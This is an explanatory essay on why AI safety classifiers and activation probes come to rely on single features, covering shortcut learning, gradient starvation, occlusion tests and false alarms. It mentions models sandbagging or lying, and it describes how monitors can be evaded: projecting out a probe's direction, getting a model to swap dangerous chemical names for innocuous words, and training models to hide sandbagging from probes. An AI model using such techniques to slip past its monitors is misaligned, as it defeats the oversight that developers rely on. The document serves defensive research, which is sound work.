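# Training safety classifiers and probes so that no single feature carries the decision

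## What does it mean for one feature to carry a decision?

Companies that run large language models use automatic detectors to screen the models' inputs and outputs. A detector computes a score from a conversation, or from the model's internal activations as it processes the conversation, and flags the case if the score passes a threshold. Harm classifiers detect dangerous text, such as a request for help with a weapon. Other detectors look for deception, such as a model lying to its user or an agent sabotaging its own task. Developers train these detectors on labelled examples, and a detector's decision can end up depending entirely on one property of those examples, such as a single word or a way of phrasing requests. The detector then misses harmful cases that lack the property, and it may flag harmless cases that have it.

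In *Nightmare at Test Time*, a paper on spam filtering and digit recognition, Globerson and Roweis (2006) argued that a classifier should not put too much weight on any single input feature, however informative it looks in training. What counts as a feature determines whether safety detectors can meet that standard and whether meeting it makes them safer.

### Detectors, scores and thresholds

A guard model is a separate language model trained to judge prompts or responses against a safety policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its newer guard model, says that Llama Guard established this approach and that WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard followed it. Guard models usually work from the text alone. The four public ones that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared had no access to the internals of the model they protected.

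Probes do use those internals. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, that vector has 4,096 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The score is w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study neural networks. They are appealing for monitoring because the model has already computed the activations, so only the weighted sum is extra. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes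 that now screen requests to Google's Gemini for cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stage that uses more computation.

AUROC measures how well a detector works. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (a harmful or deceptive one) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Among the best current results, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.987 for its strongest probes on simulated jobs in which an agent secretly pursues a second task, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions.

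The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold. Small differences matter at scale. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%. In a million exchanges, that is 500 flagged compared with 3,800 refused, and presumably most of them are harmless.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts whose harmless half deliberately contains alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset, OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions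 but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless prompts it was measured on.

### Two senses of "feature"

In one sense, a feature is a property of a text, such as containing a certain word, giving an order, or being in French. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, so features exist independently of any language model.

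In the other sense a feature is a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out this view and gave a well-known example: in the vectors that some models assign to words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen", as though gender were a direction along which one can move. If the view holds, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the text has that feature:

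x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Here z₁ is the amount of the first feature in the text and a₁ is the direction that represents it. Taking the product with the probe's weights gives

w·x = z₁(w·a₁) + z₂(w·a₂) + z₃(w·a₃) + …

The quantity w·a₁ is therefore the probe's effective weight on the first feature, which connects the two senses. A probe has one w, however many features contribute to its score, and w need not point along any of their directions. Garg and colleagues prove that even a probe vector built to read off a single feature accurately can be almost perpendicular to that feature's direction.

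How far the view holds is an open question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. The sums above require only the weak version, as long as it covers the features that affect the detector's decision. According to Elhage and colleagues, a network can also store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, but each feature then interferes slightly with the others.

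### Five features, two sets of weights

Suppose a detector uses five yes/no features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and flags any message whose weighted sum is above 4.5. One version has weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has a weight of 1.8 on each feature, so the weights total 9 in both.

| Message | Weights 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1.8 each |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, all five features | 9, flagged | 9, flagged |
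| Harmful, first feature removed | 4, missed | 7.2, flagged |
| Harmful, first and one minor feature removed | 3, missed | 5.4, flagged |
| Harmful, first and two minor features removed | 2, missed | 3.6, missed |
| Harmful, only the first feature left | 5, flagged | 1.8, missed |
| Harmless, three minor features | 3, passed | 5.4, false alarm |

The uneven detector has five weights, but its decision depends only on the first feature. That feature alone reaches 5, which is above the threshold, while the four minor features together reach only 4, which is below it. This is the clearest case of one feature carrying a decision, and counting the features with non-zero weight would not reveal it.

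The even detector flags any message that has at least three of the five features. It still flags a complete harmful message after any two features are removed, but it also flags the harmless message with three minor features and misses a harmful message that shows only the first feature. Raising its threshold to 5.5 would clear the harmless message, but then removing two features would be enough to hide the harmful one. Whether evenness, meaning how equally a linear detector spreads its weight over its features, is worth these drawbacks depends on how often harmless messages contain several minor features, how often they contain the major one, and how easily each feature can go missing.

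Deployed defences show both patterns. *StruQ* is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to take control of a model. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that *StruQ* refused 70% to 71% of harmless samples containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including a line of documentation about ignoring whitespace differences. The test set had only 61 samples, but a rate that high suggests that one such word was nearly enough to cause a refusal. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a similar fault in its own guard model, which flags benign requests that open with a stock phrase associated with attacks.

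*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) shows the other pattern, in which minor cues add up to a false alarm. The study sorted harmless prompts by how many suspicious trigger words they contained. The guard model Granite flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%. Each group had only a little over a hundred prompts, so Granite's increase was from two prompts to twelve. A third guard model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the prompts at any count, so minor cues do not always add up in this way.

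### Three faults that look alike

A detector that rests on one feature can be wrong in different ways, and the cures differ.

**The feature may be spurious**, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but not in use. Globerson and Roweis give the example of the word "hurricane", which might indicate spam for a few weeks and then stop doing so. A prompt's language can also be a spurious feature. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns about data sets that treat a foreign language or script as a form of attack, when it should appear in both safe and unsafe prompts.

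Probes for lying have this fault too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model is told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while a false answer obeys it, so a probe that has learned to track obedience will label both answers incorrectly. Other tests separated truth from how likely the model was to produce the answer, and from what a character the model was playing believed. Every probe failed at least one test. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that existing deception probes often fire on open sarcasm and on actors' lines recited on request. For harm probes, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025),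 in *False Sense of Security*, measured false positive rates of 40% to 80% on the harmless prompts in XSTest. In all these cases, the probes failed because they relied on the wrong feature, not because anyone had removed or hidden a feature.

**The feature may be sound but easy to suppress.** The name of a dangerous chemical is good evidence about the subject of a text. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to replace such names with innocuous words, and that a classifier reading only the model's output then missed the content. Suppression can also be accidental, as with the dead camera pixels that Globerson and Roweis worried about. Dropping the feature would be a mistake, because it is informative whenever it is present. Cunningham and colleagues instead had the classifier judge each response together with the prompt. Paid attackers then found 2 serious vulnerabilities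 in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. That is roughly half the rate, though the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 2 vulnerabilities.

**Several features may disappear together, and even weights don't protect against this.** The even detector in the example tolerates the loss of two features, but that count is based on features going missing one at a time. If three of the five are different words for the same subject, one change of vocabulary removes all three and the score drops from 9 to 3.6.

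Long prompts can produce the same effect without anyone intending it. The basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt. If the harmful passage takes up a tenth of the prompt and the rest contributes nothing, every feature shrinks to a tenth of its size, and a score of 9 becomes 0.9 under either set of weights. They addressed this by changing how the probe combines tokens, for instance by taking the highest-scoring token instead of the average. Globerson and Roweis acknowledge a similar limit in their mathematics. A classifier has nothing to work with if every feature can be deleted, so they allow only a fixed number of deletions per example.

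### Why the probe's own direction does not count

In one sense, every linear probe depends on a single direction, w. As Tsatsos points out, the probe's score, w·x + b, stays the same when the activation x moves in any direction perpendicular to w. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the set of all such directions the probe-invisible subspace. For one probe on a 4,096-entry activation, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions, and each additional independent probe removes only one.

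Tsatsos applied probes, unchanged, to further-trained versions of the models they came from. The further training had rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most about 0.01. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe does not use.

The same property means that anyone can disable a linear probe by removing w from the activations. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, use this step in a method for erasing information such as gender from word vectors. From each activation x one subtracts its component along w, which leaves

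Px = x − w(w·x)/(w·w)

and therefore

w·(Px) = w·x − (w·w)(w·x)/(w·w) = 0.

Every input now gets the score b. The probe flags everything or nothing, and its AUROC is 0.5.

The five-feature detectors illustrate this if one treats the five yes/no values as the activation. For the complete harmful message and the weights 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, the projection changes the values from 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 to −16/29 for the first feature and 20/29 for each of the others. The weighted sum is then (−80 + 80)/29, or zero. With five weights of 1.8, the projection sets all five values to zero, so the sum is again zero. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the detector that relies on one feature from the detector that spreads its weight evenly. The weighted sum after the projection is zero for any linear probe, however its developers trained it.

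The activations may still hold the information in other directions after the collapse. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a new classifier, trained after the projection, can often recover the property from directions the old probe had never used. A detector made of several probes, or one with a curved boundary, does not depend on a single w, but it also has parts that someone with access to the activations could remove.

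A useful claim that no single feature decides must therefore be about something other than w. It can be about concepts, such as the first feature, which the direction a₁ represents. Removing a₁ distinguishes the two detectors. If the five directions are perpendicular, the uneven detector's score falls from 9 to 4 and it misses the message, while the even detector's score falls to 7.2 and it still flags the message. The claim can instead be about changes to the text, which is closer to an attacker's situation. Someone who writes prompts cannot subtract a vector from an activation, but they can change words, style, language or length. The language model turns those changes into movements in activation space that may have little to do with w.

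A single change to a text is different from a single concept. Translation is one change but may weaken five concepts at once, and one concept, such as the intention to injure someone, may survive a dozen rewordings. A detector can therefore pass a test based on one definition of a feature and fail a test based on the other, so anyone claiming that no single feature carries the decision needs to specify which definition they are using.

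## Why do trained detectors come to rely on one feature?

A training procedure adjusts a detector's weights until the detector labels its training examples correctly, and many different sets of weights can do that. In the five-feature example, the weights 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the even weights of 1.8 both flag a harmful message with all five features and pass a message with none. The kind of solution training reaches depends on the examples and on the procedure's built-in tendency toward some solutions over others.

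### Shortcuts and simple features

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many known failures under the name shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network had learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape.

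At least three rules fit those training pictures: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would pass a test set drawn from the same source as the training data, so the results can't show which one the classifier learned. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. It could then guess fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate, but it performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

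This explains how a shortcut goes unnoticed, but not why training picks it over the intended rule when both fit. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that training prefers whatever is simplest. They built datasets in which they defined a feature's complexity as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. In one of these datasets, every feature predicted the label perfectly, but one needed only a single straight piece, while the others needed several because they placed the two classes in alternating bands.

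Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling the values of some features among the test examples, which breaks their link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features together barely changed it, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed from the data.

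The networks preferred the simple feature even when it made them less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature was noisy and allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of the test cases right. In a version with real images, each image had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

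These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjectured that the result holds more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines features rigorously and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

### Gradient starvation, step by step

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where features that appear in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a general account for classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification.

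For a detector with two labels, the loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Here m is the margin, which is the detector's score for a harmful example and minus the score for a harmless one. A large positive margin therefore means a confident correct answer. Training changes each weight in proportion to how fast the change would reduce the loss. For the weight on feature j and a harmful example, that rate is

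xⱼ × 1/(1 + eᵐ)

The first factor is the feature's own value. The second is the same for every feature in the example and shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.12 at 2 and about 0.007 at 5. Once any feature has produced a large margin, the example has almost no further effect on any weight, including the weights of features the detector has barely begun to use.

Suppose every harmful example has two features, every harmless example has their negatives, and both weights start at zero. The second feature always has size 1, and training stops when the margin reaches 5.

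| Size of the first feature | Final weight on the second feature | Share of the margin from the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10% |

The second feature predicts the label perfectly in every row, yet its weight falls by a factor of ten because the larger first feature produces most of the margin before the second one can. Its share of the margin falls with the square of the first feature's size, since a larger feature both gains weight faster and adds more to the score per unit of weight. Suppressing the first feature in the last row cuts the margin from 5 to 0.5. Longer training would raise both weights but leave their ratio at three to one.

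Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples and the network is wide enough to behave as a linear function of its parameters. If the two features never occurred in the same example, each would keep its own training signal.

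Pezeshki and colleagues also showed that a small change in the data can cause this reliance. A network learned a curved boundary between two groups of points, using both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly, opening a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training and common remedies, including dropout and penalties on large weights, did not restore the curved boundary. They compare this to a student given a chess book with the best moves marked by red arrows. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but the student has no reason to learn chess if the arrows give every answer.

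Their own remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores instead of large weights. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. Ordinary training got 23.7% of the test cases right and spectral decoupling got 68.4%, where label noise limited any method to 75%. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour, and on blank coloured images both networks followed the colour and scored 9.4%. But it had also learned the shapes and was less confident about the colour, so the shapes could outweigh it. However, they tuned the method's settings on the test condition, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut cannot do.

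### What later work revised

In the starvation account, a feature's "strength" combines how well it predicts the label with how easy it is to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates the two as predictivity and availability. The experiments used generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less accurate shortcut with a larger amplitude. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplitude, networks relied on it much more than an optimal classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks and relatively small in linear models.

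Linear probes can also come to rely on a shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a strong bias towards one in a purely linear model. Their data had one feature that determined the label exactly, a shortcut that was ten times as large as that feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 dimensions of random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but it scored under 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. This kind of training tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a sufficient margin, and using a large shortcut plus some memorised noise requires smaller weights than using the perfect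 feature.

The two results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' data had no such noise for a model to memorise. Activation probes are closer to the second case. An activation has thousands of entries, and a probe's training set often has no more examples than that, so the probe can easily memorise exceptions.

Puli and colleagues recommend losses that push all margins toward the same value. This helps, but Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that the preference can persist when training controls the margins, so margins can't be the whole explanation. In their analysis of linear networks, the weight on a feature shared by a group of examples is

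πμ / (σ² + πμ²)

where π is the group's share of the data, μ is the feature's size and σ² is the average variance within groups. With μ and σ² both equal to 1, a group that makes up 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and a group that makes up 5% gets 0.05. If the variance were zero, both weights would be 1. Common features therefore dominate because real examples vary, and no change to the loss removes that variation.

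The amount of training data also affects which feature a network relies on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus extra bits per example that increase as the rule's predictions get worse. If a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and adds 0.2 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.05, the intended rule gives the shorter description after 900/0.15 = 6,000 examples. In experiments with digits, colours and watermarks, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. More data did not always help, because with enough of it, networks switched from the digit's shape to complicated watermarks that were more predictive in training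 but unreliable elsewhere.

On this account, if the shortcut and the intended feature agree on every training example, the labels take the same number of bits to encode with either one. The simpler feature then gives the shorter total description at any dataset size, so more data of the same kind would not help.

Other recent work also finds that networks rely on a few features, but suggests that they can learn the ones they neglect. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found image networks using a few coarse patterns instead of many fine ones that predicted the label better. But Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the stacked digits and photographs and found that repeated rounds of constrained training made networks learn more about the photographs. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious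 Correlations* retrained only the last layer on data without the spurious correlation, and found that a network that bases its decision on a spurious feature often still encodes the intended one. Similarly, training a probe does not alter the language model, so a neglected feature can remain in the activations while the probe gives it hardly any weight.

### Predicting which feature a detector will use

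Most of this research used images or artificial data. A 2026 study of "feature strength" examined the same question in text classifiers built on language models, using features that included lying and harmfulness. It trained classifiers on two features that always appeared together, then tested them on examples with only one of the two. For example, one classifier was trained to separate code with Spanish text from English prose. Tests on Spanish prose and English code showed that it had learned the language rather than the presence of code.

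The study used 37 features with two values each, ranging from capital letters and hedging to refusal and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim). Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 allowed all four combinations of values. The values in each pair can be matched in two ways (Spanish with code, or Spanish with prose), which gave 1,326 contests. One language model wrote the passages and another checked that they had the intended features. The main classifiers were linear probes on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and copies of that model with all weights fine-tuned.

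For each contest between two features, the study measured how strongly the classifier favoured one over the other, in log-odds. It then gave each feature a single strength score, so that the difference between two scores predicts these log-odds. If one feature has a score of 9 and another has 4, the classifier should favour the first with log-odds of 5, or odds of about 148 to 1. When the study left out one pair at a time and predicted it from the rest, the scores correctly predicted the favoured feature for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning. So the outcome depends mostly on a stable property of each feature, and much less on the pairing.

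The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. With a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features were stronger in fine-tuned classifiers, especially harmfulness. The improvement was smaller in probes.

For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how much it changed the passage's average activation, and a short calculation explains why. Let d₁ be the change in the average activation when the first feature switches from one value to the other, and d₂ the same for the second feature. During training the two switch together, so the averages of the two classes differ by d₁ + d₂, and a probe with a strong penalty on large weights points roughly in that direction. A test passage that has the first feature but not the second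 lies (d₁ − d₂)/2 away from the midpoint between the classes. Its score relative to the midpoint is therefore proportional to

(d₁ + d₂)·(d₁ − d₂)/2 = (|d₁|² − |d₂|²)/2

The probe relies more on whichever feature shifts the activations further. As in the gradient starvation example, the formula squares the size of this shift. It does not include whether a developer cares about the feature. The calculation is approximate because features do not add up perfectly and averaging over a passage discards the order of its tokens.

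Making the weaker feature more blatant had little effect on the probes. The study rewrote passages so that, for example, every sentence was an outrageous lie, such as the claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. These changes moved the probes by an average of 0.22 log-odds units and reversed only one of 663 contests. They moved the fine-tuned classifiers by about 3.7 units, which reversed 58% of the near-ties but none of the decisive contests.

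Naming the intended feature in the prompt also affected fine-tuned classifiers and probes differently. Fine-tuned classifiers moved toward that feature in the large majority of cases, and at 27B this worked even for lying. Probes barely moved, although the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the activations they read. The instruction changed the model's answer much more than its representation of the passage. A developer who can't remove a spurious correlation may therefore have more control over a fine-tuned classifier than over a probe.

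Fine-tuning was also less predictable than probe training. Activation differences didn't explain as well which feature the model came to rely on, and a single planted word or string could be much stronger than its effect on the activations suggested. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs used neither and gave nearly every input the same label. But the probe ranking was almost identical on four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on a sample of 100 pairs.

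AI systems ran most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. According to the study, it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, though the overall story has about an 80% chance of being right. The biggest worry is the data pipeline, because the author only spot-checked the generated passages. If the writing model produced timid lies or mild harmful advice, those features would look weaker than they are. The test with blatant lies makes that a less likely explanation for the probe results, but it also used generated text. The exact ranking deserves less trust than the broad finding that pervasive surface features beat lying and sycophancy.

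### Why safety datasets invite this fault

Safety training data often contains the same kind of perfect correlations that the study created on purpose. The study gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A developer who wants a probe for sandbagging may have no natural examples, so they produce some artificially, for instance by having another model write them. The honest examples come from the model's ordinary output. Every sandbagging example then also contains traces of the pipeline that produced it, and the probe may learn to detect those traces instead of sandbagging. It would do well on held-out examples from the same dataset but miss a model that sandbags of its own accord.

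The same problem arises with sycophancy, even without an artificial pipeline. If a developer can find sycophantic replies only to users who want validation, a classifier may learn to recognise those users and miss sycophancy toward everyone else. Similar problems in training data may explain why some deception probes fail on new datasets and some hate-speech classifiers react to just the name of a group.

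The strength ranking suggests that the intended feature starts out weaker than incidental ones. A different author, format or style can leave traces in every sentence, much as a change of language does, whereas deception was a weak feature even when every sentence was false. This is an inference, because the study's 37 features did not include whether a text came from the pipeline, but a developer would need evidence to assume the opposite.

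The direct remedy is to break the correlation, for example by running honest answers through the same pipeline and labelling them honest. The study tested this by adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature. Classifiers then handled the other, unseen combination correctly for 69% of the pairs. In a related test with smaller additions, the effect depended on the number of these counterexamples rather than their proportion, so a larger dataset may not need proportionally more of them. But the remedy failed systematically when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 log-odds units, and most of those failures involved safety behaviours such as lying.

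## What does hiding part of the input reveal?

The feature-strength rankings predict what a new detector will probably come to use. To see what an existing detector does use, a developer can hide part of an input and score it again. Researchers call this occlusion. The occlusion score of a span, which can be a word, a phrase or a longer passage, is

s(x) − s(x without the span)

where s(x) is the detector's score on the full text. A positive value means that the span pushed the score upward. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), the method requires no access to a model's gradients, so outsiders can use it on any detector that returns a score.

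In the five-feature detectors, hiding a feature subtracts its weight from the message's score. A complete harmful message scores 9, which is 4.5 above the threshold, so hiding one feature changes the decision only if its occlusion score is at least 4.5. With the uneven weights, the first feature's occlusion score is 5 and every other feature's is 1. With the even weights, each feature's is 1.8. Occlusion therefore distinguishes the two detectors, while removing the probe's own direction w could not.

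This test measures whether the detector needs a feature, but a detector can also react to a feature too readily. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) scores the two separately. A word is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the decision, and sufficient to the extent that the decision stays the same when the other words change. In "I hate women", a good hate-speech classifier should treat "women" as fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, because merely mentioning women is harmless. A safety detector can therefore miss harmful inputs that lack a necessary feature and raise false alarms on harmless inputs that contain a sufficient one.

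Revealing a text gradually can help find sufficient fragments. *Safety Reconstructed* revealed XSTest prompts from left to right in steps of 10%. Several guard models often jumped from low confidence to near-certainty that a prompt was unsafe when one fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's confidence rose more smoothly. A jump can be correct, since the last word of "How to make a bomb" should change the verdict, but it is a warning sign when the fragment is an alarming word in a harmless prompt.

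### What to put in the gap

Three common ways to hide a word are to delete it, replace it with a blank marker (a mask token), or replace it with another plausible word. The choice affects the result because deletion or a blank marker can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) found that replacing an unimportant word with a padding token can make the word look important. To correct this, the paper averaged the detector's output over likely replacements from a language model.

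Replacing a hidden word with a plausible one has two problems. Balkır and colleagues point out that BERT, an early language model often used to fill such gaps, guesses the missing word correctly about half the time. Because the replacement is often the original word, a predictable word gets a low occlusion score however much the detector depends on it. The rest of a hateful sentence can also lead the model to fill the gap with something equally hateful. Balkır and colleagues therefore trained their gap-filling model only on neutral posts.

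In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of hiding tokens. They hid the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method and measured the accuracy of BERT and a similar model. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced the hidden tokens with a mask token or stopped the model from attending to them. Deleting the tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method in one comparison, and averaging over plausible replacements regularly lowered it by more than 10. They interpret high accuracy as a sign that the altered text is normal input for the model. That interpretation is doubtful for plausible replacements, because new words change the meaning of the text and sometimes should change the answer.

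Their main objection is that masking creates inputs the classifier never saw in training. Suppose a classifier learns from single words whether each is positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token. The classifier's score for that input depends on accidents such as its random starting weights, yet every occlusion score includes it. To fix this, Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example with most of its tokens hidden and the label unchanged. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on text with hidden words and nearly erased the differences between methods, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average. It also produces a different detector, so it can't show what a detector already in use relies on.

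With a probe, a developer can either hide a span from the language model or let the model read it and leave those tokens' activations out of the probe's calculation. In the second case, the activations of later tokens may still contain information about the span.

### When the giveaway text disappears

A probe is most useful if it can detect what the text does not reveal. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested whether probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias can do this. Much of the text in such tests gives the behaviour away. For example, a system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model's written reasoning may state a plan to do so. When the researchers filtered out this evidence, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

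They also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the sandbagging probe's AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and the bias probe's was 0.58, compared with 0.74. Part of the gap may come from the change of model rather than the missing text. Still, an AUROC of 0.51 is close to chance, so the sandbagging probe was no help in the case where a text-only monitor would also struggle.

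One kind of giveaway text, a system prompt with instructions to sandbag, is a spurious feature, like the traces of an artificial data pipeline. The other kind, written reasoning containing a plan, is sound evidence, but a model could leave it out.

For harm probes, *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even larger effect. Removing highly predictive words reduced AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. A complete loss of information would have reduced it only to 0.5. Instead, the probes ranked nearly all the altered harmful prompts below the harmless ones, so the altered prompts must have contained something that the probes associated with harmlessness. The drop shows that the probes' perfect score depended on the removed words, but its size does not measure how much information those words contained.

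### Harmless words in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues used plausible replacement to separate a prompt's content from its phrasing. They trained probes on the final-layer activation of each prompt's last token, using a standard set of harmful prompts and a set of ordinary instructions such as Alpaca. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, they had GPT-4o paraphrase these innocent prompts to change their phrasing.

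The table shows the share of these prompts that the probes flagged when the harmless training examples came from Alpaca. All the prompts were harmless by then, so every flag is a false alarm.

| Language model | Source of prompts | Flagged after cleaning | Flagged after cleaning and paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
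| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Hiding the harmful content usually left the decision unchanged, so for most prompts the phrasing alone was enough. Changing the classifier did not help much. On Gemma's activations, a small neural network and a second linear method also got only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts right.

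The experiment covers three of the four combinations of content and phrasing. It omits harmful content in new phrasing, which would show whether the probes miss harm when its usual form is absent. Tests on other datasets suggest that they do. Probes trained on Alpaca and a set called ForbiddenQuestions were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, but across seven language models they caught only 0% to 7.5% of HarmBench's harmful prompts, fewer than random guessing would catch. The harmful training examples were questions and the harmless ones were mostly instructions, so the probes probably learned to flag questions. HarmBench's prompts are largely instructions, which such probes would label harmless.

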